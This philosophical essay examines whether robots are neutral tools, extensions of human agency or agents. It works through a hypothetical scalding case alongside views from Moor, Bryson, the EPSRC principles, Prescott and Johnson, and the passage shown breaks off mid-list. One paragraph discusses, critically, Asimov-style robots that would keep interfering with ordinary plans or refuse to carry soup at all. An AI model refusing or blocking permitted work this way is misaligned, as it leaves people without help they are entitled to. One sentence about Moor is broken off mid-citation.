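# The normative status of robots: tools, extensions of human agency, or non-human agents

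## What it means to give a robot a normative status

The normative status of a robot is its place in the practices by which people hold one another to account and set standards of conduct. Giving a robot a normative status means deciding who is accountable for what it does and which norms its behaviour must meet. Both decisions depend on facts about the robot, such as what it senses and how it selects its movements, and on facts about the people around it, such as who gave the order, who wrote the software and who was watching. A theory of normative status is a rule for making these decisions from the facts, so two philosophers who agree on every fact can still disagree about accountability and norms because they hold different theories.

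The main proposals treat a robot as a neutral tool, as an extension of a human agent, or as an agent in its own right. A hypothetical case illustrates the differences. A home robot is carrying a pan of hot soup when its owner tells it to hurry. It speeds up and spills the soup, which scalds a visiting child. The maker updates the robot's software every month, so the program that set the pace may be only weeks old. A remote operator could have taken over but did not. None of these people wanted the child to be hurt or chose the movement that spilled the soup.

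### Robots, agents and norms

The word "robot" derives from the Czech *robota*, forced labour, and became known through Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which premiered in January 1921 and featured artificial humans who worked in a factory. Čapek credited his brother Josef with coining the word. *Social Robots and Society* (Nyholm et al., 2023) reports that many researchers now hesitate to define "robot", because it is used for so many sorts of machine and because some common definitions would include smartphones. Those who do define it usually describe an embodied machine that has sensors and actuators (motors, grippers, wheels) and serves a specified task. A Roomba vacuum cleaner fits this definition, since it can detect a chair and drive around it.

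Questions of status call for a slightly tighter definition of a robot as a physical machine that senses its surroundings, selects its next movement by computation and acts without step-by-step human control. A chatbot is not a robot in this sense because it has no body. Some factory machines also fall short or barely qualify. Müller (2020) points out in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that typical industrial robots follow completely defined scripts with very little sensory input. In its robotics vocabulary, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2021) requires a robot to have "a degree of autonomy" and classes an arm that a person steers from a distance as a "robotic device". The draft of the next edition (ISO, 2025) notes that a mobile robot may still have means for remote control alongside its autonomous operation. The soup carrier with an operator on standby is therefore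 a robot, but it would have been closer to a hand tool if the operator had controlled it all the way from stove to table.

An agent is something that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals. Philosophers dispute whether this requires a mind, and their proposed tests for agency give different results for the same robot. A moral agent is an agent whose actions others can judge as right or wrong and attribute to it. On most accounts, others can also blame it for those actions. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong. According to Müller, moral agents have responsibilities, while moral patients have rights because harm to them matters. An animal that feels pain but cannot make justified choices is a moral patient but not a moral agent. On the usual view, every moral agent is also a moral patient. Robots challenge that view, because a machine that acted on moral reasons but felt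 nothing would be a moral agent that could not be hurt.

A norm is a standard of behaviour in a community. A descriptive norm is what people usually do, and an injunctive norm is what others expect them to do. The two can differ. For example, perhaps most adults in a hurry carry hot pans past children, while nearly everyone thinks they should wait until the child has moved. A robot that copied these adults would then violate the injunctive norm.

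### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

Three meanings of "responsible" matter in the soup case. Anything that helped bring about an outcome is causally responsible for it, including the robot's arm, the owner's order, or a patch of ice on which someone slips. Moral responsibility makes blame fitting, and most accounts reserve it for those who had some control over what happened and could have known what was at stake. Legal responsibility is a duty to pay or a punishment that the law assigns, and it can fall on someone who did nothing blameworthy. In many countries, for example, a manufacturer must compensate people injured by a defective product even if nobody proves carelessness.

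People who deal with the same machine usually share responsibility for it. In Müller's example of a car, the maker is responsible for its technical safety, the driver for the driving, the mechanic for the maintenance and the public authorities for the condition of the roads. Each is responsible for a task they took on beforehand. With a home robot, the tasks are harder to separate. The owner gives an order but does not steer the robot, and the maker keeps changing the product after the sale. The operator can step in, but it is less clear whether they have a duty to. ISO defines an operator as the person designated to "start, monitor and stop" the intended operation, which suggests a duty to monitor, though a definition cannot impose one.

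One of the three kinds of responsibility can be present without the others. Nyholm and colleagues imagine a care robot that gives an elderly person the wrong advice about what to wear for the weather. The person falls ill, a relative complains, and the company points to small print that denies all blame and advises customers to use the robot at their own risk. The cause of the illness is clear, but nobody accepts the blame. The chapter presents a dilemma in which people must either rethink moral responsibility so that it can accommodate artificial agents or limit how far robots may take on important roles in personal relationships. The small print may simply protect someone who is to blame, however, and philosophers speak of a responsibility gap only where blame seems called for and no one meets the conditions for it.

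Given these distinctions, the three classifications lead to different judgements about the scalded child. According to the instrumental theory, which treats all technology as a means to human ends, the robot is a neutral tool, and the owner, maker and operator share responsibility as they would for a burn from a faulty kettle. If the robot is an extension of human agency, it acted for its owner with abilities its maker supplied, and the burn is part of what the owner and maker did through it. If the robot is an agent in its own right, the hurried movement was its own action and can be judged careless, whether or not it makes sense to blame a machine.

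### Two earlier classifications

*The Five Robots* (Steinert, 2014) groups the discussion of robot ethics into four clusters. The first treats robots as mere means to a goal. In the soup case, the question would be whether the owner used the machine sensibly. The second treats robots as recipients of ethical behaviour, and the question would be whether anyone may kick the robot afterwards. The third treats robots as moral agents, which raises the question of whether this one acted wrongly. The fourth concerns the influence of robots on society, such as how hospitality changes when machines serve the guests. Steinert also proposes a "meta-perspective", from which ethicists and roboticists would examine what shapes their own discipline and thinking.

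These clusters are topics, and one person can work on all of them without contradiction. The tool, extension and agent views are competing accounts of who is responsible for a particular movement of a robot. Only two of Steinert's clusters, means and moral agents, correspond directly to these views, and the extension of human agency has no cluster of its own. His list is most useful for keeping different questions separate. Whether people may mistreat a robot is a question about moral patients, and answering it does not settle who pays for the child's burns. In *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, Asaro similarly distinguishes the ethical systems inside robots, the ethics of the people who design and use robots, and the ethics of how people treat robots. He argues that a good robot ethic should address all three together by considering robots as socio-technical systems, and he places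 robots on a continuum between amoral things and fully autonomous moral agents.

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, sorted the machines themselves. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, restated four kinds of ethical agent that he had first distinguished in 2006:

- An *ethical impact agent* is any agent whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's example is the robotic camel jockey in Qatar, which reduced the need for enslaved boys as riders.
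- An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations, typically safety or security, built into its design. Moor cites cash machines and the devices that warn pilots of the ground. A home robot would belong here if its arm could not move fast while holding something hot.
- An *explicit ethical agent* identifies ethical information, applies general principles to it (or at least acts as if it did) and resolves conflicts between them. Moor's examples are fictional, chiefly the robots of Isaac Asimov's stories, which may not injure a human or let one come to harm, and which must obey orders except where obedience would break that rule.
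- A *full ethical agent* makes ethical judgements and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality, meaning mental states that are about something. Normal adult humans are the model. No existing robot is an accepted example; Čapek's factory workers, who come to want their freedom, would be candidates.

One of Asimov's robots, if told to hurry with the soup, would put the child's safety above the order and walk. Moor doubts that such rules would serve people well if a robot followed them strictly. Most human plans involve some risk of harm, so the robot would keep interfering with them, and in a house with children it might refuse to carry soup at all.

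The kinds overlap. Moor allows that one machine can belong to several, and that the step from implicit to explicit may be a matter of degree. A machine can also go from good to bad without any alteration. In Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*|

A faulty program that compares dates by their last two digits is harmless before 2000 and harmful afterwards, even though the program stays the same. By contrast, monthly updates change a robot's code, and may change what kind of thing it is.

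In *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, Czyszczoń (2025) classifies most present-day systems, including autonomous vehicles, as implicit agents because designers hard-code their moral behaviour as safety constraints, while explicit agents remain largely a research programme. This classification suits a robot with a fixed speed limit, but it is less suited to a robot whose controlling AI model receives written rules in ordinary language and applies them to new situations. For the latter, Moor's remark about degrees seems the better guide. Czyszczoń also objects that Moor's scale has only one dimension and proposes adding a system's complexity, autonomy and predictability.

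Wandmacher (2016) raises a more basic objection in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, arguing that Moor's weaker "agents" are not agents at all. This is persuasive at the bottom of the scale. Moor counts a digital watch as an ethical impact agent if it gets its owner to appointments on time, but a watch pursues no goal. The objection needs more argument when applied to a machine that compares principles and acts on the result.

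Moor himself claims little about blame. He writes that robots short of full ethical agency would have no rights, and that people could hold them causally responsible and then repair them. Competence doesn't settle what a robot may decide, either. A robot might be good at choosing someone's next meal, and that person could still justifiably prefer to choose. Moor's scale grades only the machine, but a normative status also depends on the people around it. Two identical soup-carrying robots belong to the same kind on his scale even if one operator was watching the kitchen and the other had no working camera, but few people would blame the two operators equally.

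### Two meanings of "autonomous"

Engineers call a robot autonomous when it operates without human intervention. ISO defines autonomy as the ability to perform "intended tasks" in this way, based on current state and sensing, and treats it as a matter of degree. Someone other than the robot decides what those tasks are. Totschnig (2019) explains in *Fully autonomous AI* that this usage assumes a fixed goal. A self-driving car, for example, has the purpose of getting from one place to another safely and efficiently, and "autonomous" concerns only whether it can find the right manoeuvres on its own. Philosophers generally mean something stronger. Following Kant, they call an agent autonomous if it gives itself the law, meaning that it decides for itself what its goal or principle of action will be. A machine with a predetermined and unchangeable purpose lacks this kind of autonomy, even if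 it operates without human intervention.

Whether any machine could have the stronger kind is disputed. According to Totschnig, the predominant view in the literature on the long-term risks of AI is that an artificial agent could not rationally change its final goal, because doing so would work against that goal. He replies that this view rests on questionable assumptions about goals and values, and that a machine with a general understanding of the world and of itself might change its goal as it develops. He does not claim that anyone can build such a machine today. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2026) is more dismissive, writing in *Limits of Autonomy* that robots which proactively determine their own behaviour are probably a "total anthropomorphic myth". She also reports pilot results in which people who received more information about a robot's workings understood it better and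 perceived it as less autonomous.

Confusing the two senses of autonomy produces a bad argument whose flaw is easy to miss: the home robot is autonomous, autonomous beings are responsible for what they do, so the robot is responsible for the burn. The conclusion does not follow, because the first premise is true in the engineers' sense and the second is plausible only in the philosophers'. As Müller points out, responsibility implies autonomy, but a system can have degrees of technical autonomy without raising any issue of responsibility. Funk and Coeckelbergh (2020), in *(Technical) Autonomy as Concept in Robot Ethics*, trace the mistake to the use of human vocabulary for technical functions. "Autonomous" describes a fact about a machine but expresses a normative claim about a person, so a speaker who switches between the two uses infers what ought to be from what is.

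Funk and Coeckelbergh replace the single word "tool" with a scale of six forms of technical tool. It begins with the hand axe, for which the human body supplies the energy, movement and control, and ends with a totally autonomous machine, which they regard as science fiction though not inconceivable. Social robots fall into the two forms just below that machine. With "embedded technical autonomy", people set the ends and the robot deals with unforeseen situations while pursuing them. With "technical semi-autonomy", the robot also sets some aims, under human monitoring. For instance, it detects that its user keeps forgetting his door key and starts memory games with him. Nobody told the robot to do that, so the engineers' sense of autonomy already includes setting some aims, but the robot still has no say over the purpose the games serve.

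Even careful definitions can combine the two senses of autonomy. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) defines "fully autonomous" AI, the highest of its three levels, as a system that can develop its own objectives and operates without responsible human oversight. A system can have either feature without the other. An unsupervised soup carrier has no objectives of its own in Kant's sense, and a machine that did choose its objectives could still have a supervisor who could stop it.

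A robot can entirely lack autonomy in the philosophers' sense and still make a movement that no person selected. The owner said "hurry" but nothing about speed or path, the maker was not in the room, and the operator did not touch the controls. Someone who infers that a human must have controlled the pan, because the robot did not choose its own ends, makes the same confusion in the other direction.

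## Robots as neutral tools

The tool view rests on the instrumental theory, which holds that humans alone are responsible for what technology does because it is only a means to their ends. The view does not require that a human control a robot at every moment. Its defenders often add that a tool is neither good nor bad until somebody uses it. The phrase "neutral tool" combines these two claims, but they are separate, and most arguments against one do not refute the other.

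The value neutrality thesis is the claim that artefacts carry no values of their own and that only their uses are good or bad. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, illustrates it with a knife, which one person may use to murder an innocent and another to peel an apple for someone who is starving. The instrumental theory concerns only who is accountable, and it applies whether or not the knife itself can be morally evaluated.

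Someone can accept the instrumental theory and reject neutrality. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, lists artefacts that philosophers have offered as counterexamples to neutrality, including the gas chambers of the Holocaust, speed bumps, and city benches with spikes that stop homeless people from lying down. Even if such a bench embodies hostility to homeless people, nobody would hold the bench responsible. The council that ordered it and the designer are to blame, and they deserve more blame because the hostility is part of the design rather than the result of later misuse.

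The neutrality thesis can work against the instrumental theory by hiding some of the humans who should answer for harm. According to an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the thesis comforts inventors and engineers because it seems to absolve them of the ill effects of their creations. Heyndels likewise warns that developers can use it to evade responsibility. If uses can be good or bad but designs cannot, the inquiry into the child's burn covers the owner's order to hurry but not the maker's decision about how fast a robot may move with a hot pan.

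### From "made for human ends" to "never has duties"

The usual source for the instrumental theory is the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, though he did not support it. His essay on technology begins from the everyday definition of technology as a means to an end, which he thought correct but did not think captured the essence of technology. In *On Guns and other Devices*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg says most people believe that means are neutral, and gives as an example the American gun lobby's slogan that people, not guns, kill people. He contrasts this belief with the view that technologies have implications for values and ways of life, since a society in which guns circulate freely differs from one that strictly controls them. People who hold this second view can still be instrumentalists about responsibility, because the gun laws they usually want apply to humans.

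Lindner, Wächter and Nebel (2019), in *Social Robotics*, a set of lecture slides that draws on the philosopher David Gunkel's critique, present the instrumental theory as an argument. Its premise is that computer systems are not moral agents and can never be, however automatic or seemingly intelligent they become. It follows that ascribing agency to a machine is a logical error and that blaming one is also irresponsible, because it lets people say that the computer did it. These conclusions do follow, but a critic would dispute the premise. A more persuasive argument would start from something that everyone accepts:

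1. People make robots and use them for human ends.
2. A robot is therefore only a means and has no ends of its own.
3. Only something with ends of its own can have duties.
4. A robot can therefore never have duties, and any duties that concern its behaviour belong to people.

The word "only" makes the second step weak. A restaurant owner employs a cook for the owner's ends, but the cook still has her own ends and a duty not to injure the guests. Being made for a purpose doesn't rule out having duties either. If a couple have a child so that someone will take over the farm, the child will still grow up to have obligations.

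An instrumentalist can reply that the cook and the child, unlike robots, can understand why scalding someone is wrong and hold back for that reason. This is a good reply for any home robot that exists today, but it bases the conclusion on the capacities robots lack rather than on how they are made and used. It also shows only that robots do not have duties, not that they never could. If Totschnig is right that a machine might one day change its own final goal, even the statement that robots have no ends of their own would be true only for a time.

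### Values that designers build in

Philosophers seldom defend neutrality at length. The clearest exception is Joseph Pitt, whose 2014 article has the gun lobby's slogan in its title. As Heyndels summarises it, Pitt's argument is that an artefact could embody moral values only if people could identify those values empirically from the artefact, and since nobody can, artefacts cannot embody them. Pitt defines a value as a person's or group's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs that motivates action. On this definition, steel and plastic have no values because they cannot endorse anything.

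Miller objects that the definition risks settling the question in advance. Heyndels agrees, and argues that Pitt has confused values such as fairness and loyalty, which people endorse, with the act of endorsing them. If a value is something people endorse, the fact that a bench endorses nothing does not show that its design cannot promote or go against a value.

Critics of neutrality must still explain how anyone could find a value in an artefact. Heyndels argues that neutrality looks obvious only to someone who describes artefacts in purely physical terms. A hammer is a hammer because somebody made it to do something, and a description of its mass and shape leaves that out. An adequate description must mention function and intention, and researchers can establish functions empirically, as they do in biology and the social sciences. An artefact may then be value-laden because of its intended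 function or because of a harmful function that nobody intended.

Pitt's claim is also unusually easy to refute. He holds that artefacts *cannot* embody values, so one possible counterexample is enough. Historians dispute the story that the planner Robert Moses had bridges designed to make parts of New York hard to reach by public transport, but even if it is false, it would count against Pitt as long as someone could build such bridges. Heyndels also mentions a weaker form of neutrality, in which artefacts do embody values but these always conflict and cancel out. He doubts that such a calculation makes sense, or that the values would cancel in every case.

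Suppose the engineers in the soup case limited the speed of the robot's arm near hot liquids but programmed the robot to raise the limit when it heard the word "hurry". They would have weighed quick service against the risk of a burn, and their judgement would apply in every kitchen with one of these robots, whether or not the owners agreed with it. An investigator could find that judgement in the code and test records, or by timing the robot with and without a child in the room. Pitt could answer that the investigator had found the engineers' values, not values in the robot. That answer is hard to refute, but instrumentalists can accept it with little damage to their position, because either way the engineers made the judgement and can be asked to justify it.

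Costa and Andrade criticise Pitt's arguments one by one and recommend value sensitive design, an approach they take from the philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes. Under this approach, moral values must play a part in both the construction and the analysis of artefacts. Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, also rejects neutrality. He accepts that artefacts may come to embody values through their designed properties, but he finds several shortcomings in accounts of this kind and turns to the possibilities for action that artefacts offer. A robot that speeds up on command lets its owner endanger a child from another room, which a tray does not.

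### The EPSRC principles of robotics

The best-developed official version of the tool view is British. In September 2010 two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, brought together people from technology, industry, the arts, law and the social sciences for a retreat on robotics. The group drafted five principles, which appeared online in 2011 and which Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, later published with their original commentary. In shortened form, they are:

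1. Robots are multi-use tools. Nobody should design them solely or primarily to kill or harm humans, except in the interests of national security.
2. Humans, not robots, are responsible agents. People should design and operate robots to comply, as far as is practicable, with existing laws, rights and freedoms, including privacy.
3. Robots are products. Their designers should use processes that assure safety and security.
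4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users, and a robot's machine nature should be transparent.
5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The group started from Asimov's laws and rejected them, partly for the practical reason that no robot could know all the ways a human might come to harm. The more important objection was that Asimov's laws apply to robots, whereas Boden and colleagues think any law must apply to the humans who design and use robots. In their commentary, they describe robots as "just tools, designed to achieve goals and desires that humans specify".

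The principles combine the instrumental theory with an implicit rejection of the neutrality thesis, which the group never discusses by name. A rule against designing robots primarily to kill would be pointless if only the uses of a robot could be wrong. The rule against deception also applies to a robot's design, whatever its owner later does with it.

Joanna Bryson, one of the drafters, writes in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016) that the funders feared the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. The academics worried more that people identify with machines so readily that a company or government could escape blame by presenting a robot as the responsible party. The drafters therefore wanted manufacturers to have the same responsibility for a robot as for a car or a power tool. This political reason for treating robots as tools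 would remain a good one even if some robot turned out to be more than a tool.

Boden and colleagues go too far at one point in their commentary, where they write that if a robot malfunctions and causes damage, "a human will be to blame", and that the responsibility for a robot's unlawful actions will always be both legal and moral. A legislature can ensure that somebody always pays for the damage, even when nobody deserves blame for it.

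### Bryson's argument that builders have a choice

Bryson's own argument does not depend on what robots are like at present. In the deliberately provocatively titled *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) explains that by "slaves" she means servants whom people own, and that a robot can be a servant without being a person. People design, make and own robots. They determine a robot's goals directly, or indirectly by specifying how it acquires its intelligence. Its builders therefore decide whether it has the features that would create obligations towards it. In *clones should not be slaves*, Bryson (2015) adds the economic premise that people will own whatever they manufacture, and concludes that nobody should manufacture a moral subject, since it is wrong to own one.

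The chapter concludes that builders have a duty to make robots to which their owners have no obligations. Builders would mass-produce the robot's body, continuously back up its memory elsewhere so that a replacement could carry on after a fire, and not program it to suffer. Nobody would then need to hesitate over whether to save a person or a robot from a burning building.

Bryson (2016), in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, generalises the argument. She argues that because societies shape both their ethical systems and their artefacts, philosophers have to ask what moral status to assign robots and what status to build them to merit, rather than simply discover it. She proposes that the resulting ethics should be coherent and should disturb existing norms as little as possible. She finds no coherent reason to build machines that would compete with people for resources or status, and concludes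 that people are "obliged not to build AI we are obliged to".

Bryson's definition of moral action is permissive. An agent acts morally if it has more than one action open to it, society considers one of them more beneficial, and the agent can recognise which one society approves of and act on that information. She is confident that engineers can program a machine to recognise which actions are more acceptable and choose accordingly. A soup-carrying robot that recognised that people expect it to wait for the child, and waited, would come close to meeting her definition. She still holds its makers responsible, because they controlled whether and how it came to exist, and blaming the robot would mean disowning their design. She thinks machine learning does not change this, because engineers understand the principles of optimisation even when they cannot interpret each part of the result. Her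 argument seems right about the maker's general duty of care but is less convincing about a particular spill, which an engineer may be unable to predict from a general understanding of optimisation.

The argument supplies what the inference from manufacture and use lacked. It supports the "never" in "robots never have duties" as a policy that people should neither build robots that bear duties nor classify robots as bearing them. If a company nevertheless built a robot that deserved moral consideration, Bryson's argument would imply that the company had acted wrongly, but not how people should treat the robot. She considers the possibility that useful intelligence will turn out to require pain and social striving. She writes that there is no evidence for this so far, and that if evidence appeared, people should stop and work out how much agency to permit. She also concedes that whether avoidance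 is the most ethical choice is "still open to debate".

### Tools that people wield and machines that run themselves

A hammer does nothing unless someone swings it. Lindner and colleagues describe an objection to treating robots as tools, based on Karl Marx's distinction between tools and machines. A machine uses its own tools to do what a worker used to do with similar ones, so it replaces the worker. By this reasoning, a driverless car replaces the driver rather than the ordinary car, and the soup-carrying robot replaces the person who would have held the tray.

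Such a person would have seen the child, and might have ignored the order to hurry. Bryson gives an example of what can be lost when a machine takes over a job: an unstaffed railway station works well until a train misses its scheduled stop at six on a Sunday morning, and nobody is there to apologise and arrange a taxi to the airport. She concludes that automation can lower a company's responsibility from what a human could reasonably do to what the machine can do, which depends largely on the buyer's budget. This is a reason to hold companies to the human standard, and so it favours the instrumental theory, although it undermines the comparison with a hammer.

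Bryson also draws a rule from the comparison that fits the soup case poorly. She writes that damage caused by a tool is ordinarily the operator's fault, but that the manufacturer may be at fault if poor manufacturing made it malfunction. In the soup case, the owner gave an order but operated nothing, the remote operator did not intervene, and the robot may have worked exactly as its maker specified. Her later example fits better. The owner of a dog or car that kills a child is not a murderer, but may be guilty of negligence or manslaughter for losing control of it. By the same reasoning, people are responsible for how they designed, deployed and supervised a robot, even though none of them made the movement that did the damage. This lets the instrumental theory cover machines that run themselves, as long as somebody was careless. If the maker, owner and operator all took reasonable care,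 the theory's defenders must either call the burn an accident or find grounds for blame other than carelessness.

### Prescott's objection and the replies to it

In *Robots are not just tools*, Prescott (2017) criticizes the wording of the EPSRC principles. Prescott, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield and a director of a company that develops companion robots, accepts that robots are multi-use tools and that most are currently little more than that. He objects that the drafters moved from this description of present robots to the much stronger claim that robots are "just tools", which rules out their being anything else, such as companions. He sees no reason in principle why emotions or intelligence should be unique to humans, and suggests that robots have a "liminal" status, neither living in quite the way organisms are nor simply mechanical.

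Prescott separates what robots are from how people see them, which gives four possible situations. The EPSRC principles deal with only one, in which robots are just tools and people see them as such unless a deceptive design misleads them. In another, robots are just tools but people attribute feelings to them, however obvious it is that they are machines. He cites a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, in which viewers of a simple animation described moving geometric shapes as living beings, mostly as people. In the other two, robots have significant psychological capacities, which people either recognise or fail to notice.

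Bryson writes that the principles communicate advisable practice and do not try to determine what is possible. On this view, it might be feasible to build a robot that suffers, but doing so would be as unethical as fitting a car with faulty brakes. This answers the charge that the drafters ignored future robots, though it doesn't excuse their language. Prescott points out that they wrote "are" where they could have written "should be". If they had written that robots should remain tools, the principles would have lost little, and Prescott would have had to address the policy itself.

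Classing robots as companions threatens the instrumental theory less than it first appears to. A dog can be a companion, but its owner is still responsible if it bites a visitor. Prescott's examples may show that a robot is more than a means, but not that it is accountable for anything.

Bryson and Prescott also agree about perception more than their titles suggest. Bryson says that the transparency principle is meant to support informed long-term decisions, and that people can be emotionally engaged by a robot while knowing what it is, as they are by fictional characters. Prescott makes almost the same point about the Heider and Simmel animation. They differ on how much information helps, which is an empirical question. Bryson's pilot results on perceived autonomy give her some support but do not show whether people who know how a robot works would treat it differently after living with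 it for a year.

Prescott's case of unnoticed capacities is harder for Bryson to answer. Prescott cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's warning that people could build robots that suffer without realising it. Bryson maintains that builders can leave suffering out, and that they have already done so in many systems. This assumes that someone can tell which systems suffer. There is no agreed test for suffering in a machine, so a careful builder might violate Bryson's rule without knowing it. But this difficulty concerns what people might owe to a robot, and gives no reason to think that the robot owed anything to the child.

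### Norms for makers and owners

Torrance observes in *Will Robots Need Their Own Ethics?* that if robots are tools, robot ethics concerns only human responsibilities towards the human community and the environment. Every norm then applies to a person or an organisation. For example, someone carrying soup should wait until a child in the way has moved. The tool view turns this norm into a product standard that requires makers to build robots that stop when a child is in the way. The standard must still specify the robot's behaviour in detail, but if a robot fails to stop, its maker has violated the norm, not the robot.

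Product standards depend on a description of the product's task. Boddington (2017), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, notes that what counts as safe depends on how people characterise the task. A robot that is safe for carrying soup across an empty kitchen may be unsafe for carrying it through a family party, and the maker does not know which the owner will ask for. Safety therefore depends partly on rules of use. Boden and colleagues say that owners must sometimes supervise users, as when a parent buys a robot to play with a child. A sensible rule for the soup carrier would forbid telling it to hurry while children are nearby, and the operator would also need a rule about when to take over.

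The same commentary proposes a register modelled on the one for British cars. The scalded child's parents could use it to look up who was responsible for the robot, and the law could then divide liability between that person and others, such as the designer. The group also removed a phrase that would have allowed makers or owners to give robots "self-defence" capabilities, on the grounds that no robot should be armed to protect itself.

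Torrance thinks rules for humans will not be enough if robots become common. He argues that people will need a "paraethics", a set of quasi-moral expectations about how robots treat people and how people treat robots, even if robots can have no genuine moral responsibilities. He expects manufacturers to build such constraints into their designs before large-scale production. An instrumentalist could accept nearly all of this by treating each expectation of a robot as a requirement on its manufacturer.

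Monthly updates complicate those requirements. Boden and colleagues want every safeguard in place "before a robot is ever released to market", which works for a kettle because it doesn't change after testing. But an update can raise the speed limit on the robot's arm long after the sale. A product standard for such a robot would have to cover each new software version, and the maker would need to tell owners when an update changes how the robot responds to "hurry".

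## Robots as extensions of human agency

Defenders of the tool view can name the people who should have taken more care with the soup, but they compare robots to hammers and kettles, which do not choose a path across a kitchen. Several theories fall between the tool view and the view that a robot is an agent in its own right. They accept that the robot acts in a limited sense, since it heads for the table and steers around the chairs, but they hold that its agency derives from people or belongs to a larger unit that includes people.

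### Designer, artefact and user

Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, measures machines against what she calls the traditional account of moral agency. On this account, behaviour counts as action, and so is open to moral judgement, only if it meets five conditions:

1. The agent has an internal state made up of beliefs, desires and other mental states, one of which is an intending to act.
2. There is an outward, bodily event, such as a movement of the agent's arm.
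3. The internal state causes that event.
4. The event has an effect on the outside world.
5. The effect helps or harms a moral patient.

The soup carrier meets the last four conditions. Its arm and wheels move, states of its computer cause the movement, the soup spills, and a child suffers burns. Johnson thinks computers generally meet these four easily but fail the first. She argues that they have no mental states, and that even if someone called their internal states mental, none would be an intending to act. She illustrates what is missing with John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about Mary and each have a gun within reach. Only John shoots. He formed an intending to act, which Johnson attributes to his freedom.

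Some machines, like humans, are not fully predictable, and neural networks learn to behave in ways that their programmers cannot follow. Johnson replies that people have no way of knowing whether this indeterminacy resembles human freedom in the morally relevant respect, which she admits is mysterious. Her reply justifies doubt about whether machines are free, but not her conclusion that computer systems "can never be" independent moral agents. *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?* objects that her idea of moral autonomy relies on unnecessary metaphysical assumptions. Philosophers who prefer functional tests of agency, based only on what a system can do, do not require freedom.

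Johnson argues that computers have a kind of intentionality because their designers made them to turn certain inputs into certain outputs. The designer intentionally builds this in, and the user intentionally activates it. When a person acts with a machine, the designer, artefact and user all contribute to the action, and Johnson thinks moral evaluation should cover all three. She calls the artefact "effectively a prosthetic" because the user could not act in the same way without it.

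Johnson's simplest example is a landmine that kills a child years after soldiers laid it. Nobody intended to kill that child, but the intentions of the designer and the soldiers explain why the mine was in the field and why it exploded, whereas no one's intentions explain a falling rock. Johnson then considers a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in each and learns better methods as it goes, until neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it works. She thinks the learning makes no difference, because the program learns the way its designer programmed it to, and people who release something they don't fully understand are taking a risk. She also thinks it is dangerous to credit such programs with independent moral agency, because this hides the human decisions behind them and makes technology look as if it developed by itself.

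In the soup case, the maker set the robot up to move faster on hearing "hurry", and the owner said the word. Neither wanted the burn, but their intentions explain why a hot pan was crossing the kitchen at that speed, and both may have taken a risk they shouldn't have. The remote operator is harder to classify. An operator who only watches is not a user in Johnson's sense, because a user provides input. If the operator takes the controls, the operator becomes the user and the owner is then someone who made a request.

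Johnson writes that the designer, program and user in the worm example "acted as one". This is plausible when the designer and user both want to break into computers, but less so when a user tells a household robot to hurry with soup, because the robot's maker may have hoped that nobody would give it that instruction.

### Surrogate agents

In *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, Johnson and Powers (2009) model the moral agency of computers on that of human surrogates, who act on behalf of someone else in a role with its own special morality. They think earlier debates were wrong to look for a machine with the intelligence or consciousness of a moral person. A lawyer negotiating a settlement, for example, acts as a surrogate when she tries to get a good result for the client rather than for herself. In an earlier abstract of the work, Johnson and Powers give the examples of stockbrokers, lawyers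 and performers' managers, whose personal interest in the matter is in fulfilling their role.

The abstract compares computer programs with human agents such as brokers. A client authorises a broker to do a range of things to achieve some outcome, and a user deploys a program for the same reason. Both client and user supply information and expect the agent to stay within certain limits. But a human agent often has a duty to gather information and keep it up to date, whereas the adequacy of a computer's information depends on the program and on the person it serves.

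Unlike the comparison with a prosthesis, this model provides norms for the robot's conduct. A lawyer may not bribe a witness, even if her client tells her to win by any means, and a good waiter who has been told to hurry still lets a child pass. By that standard, the soup carrier performed its role badly, whether or not it has a mind. It also served its owner badly, because the owner wanted dinner soon but surely did not want a guest scalded. A competent surrogate would have served the interest behind the order instead of following the order literally.

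It is less clear what should happen when a robot falls short of its role. If a broker is careless, the client can sue and a court can find the broker liable. Johnson and Powers infer that people should develop standards of diligence and authority for computer agents, perhaps before putting them into operation. But a robot has no money to pay damages and no licence to lose, so a person or company would have to bear the consequences. Van den Hoven and Weckert's introduction to *Information Technology and Moral Philosophy*, the volume containing the chapter, describes Johnson and Powers as holding that computer systems can be moral agents while leaving open whether they can have moral responsibility. This is compatible with Johnson's own position, because she denied only that computers are moral agents *alone*, and a surrogate always has a client.

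According to Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, agency law requires both the principal and the agent to be persons. Under that rule, a home robot cannot be its owner's legal agent, however closely its work resembles a waiter's.

The surrogate model also has a moral limit. Lawyers and brokers owe their special duties mainly to the people who hired them. Their duties to bystanders, such as the child in the soup case, come from ordinary morality and law, so the model doesn't supply the most important norm in that case. A remote operator who takes control fits the model much better than the robot does, because the operator is a person who acts for the owner, can refuse a dangerous order and can answer for having obeyed one.

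### Nyholm's collaborations

On 14 February 2016, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in Mountain View, California, and Google accepted some of the responsibility. In May, a Tesla in autopilot mode hit a truck that its sensors had missed, and the man in the car died. Tesla stated that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, begins with these crashes. He thinks that ethicists have been too quick to write about such machines as if they acted independently, and he distinguishes four grades of agency, each of which an agent may have only within a limited domain:

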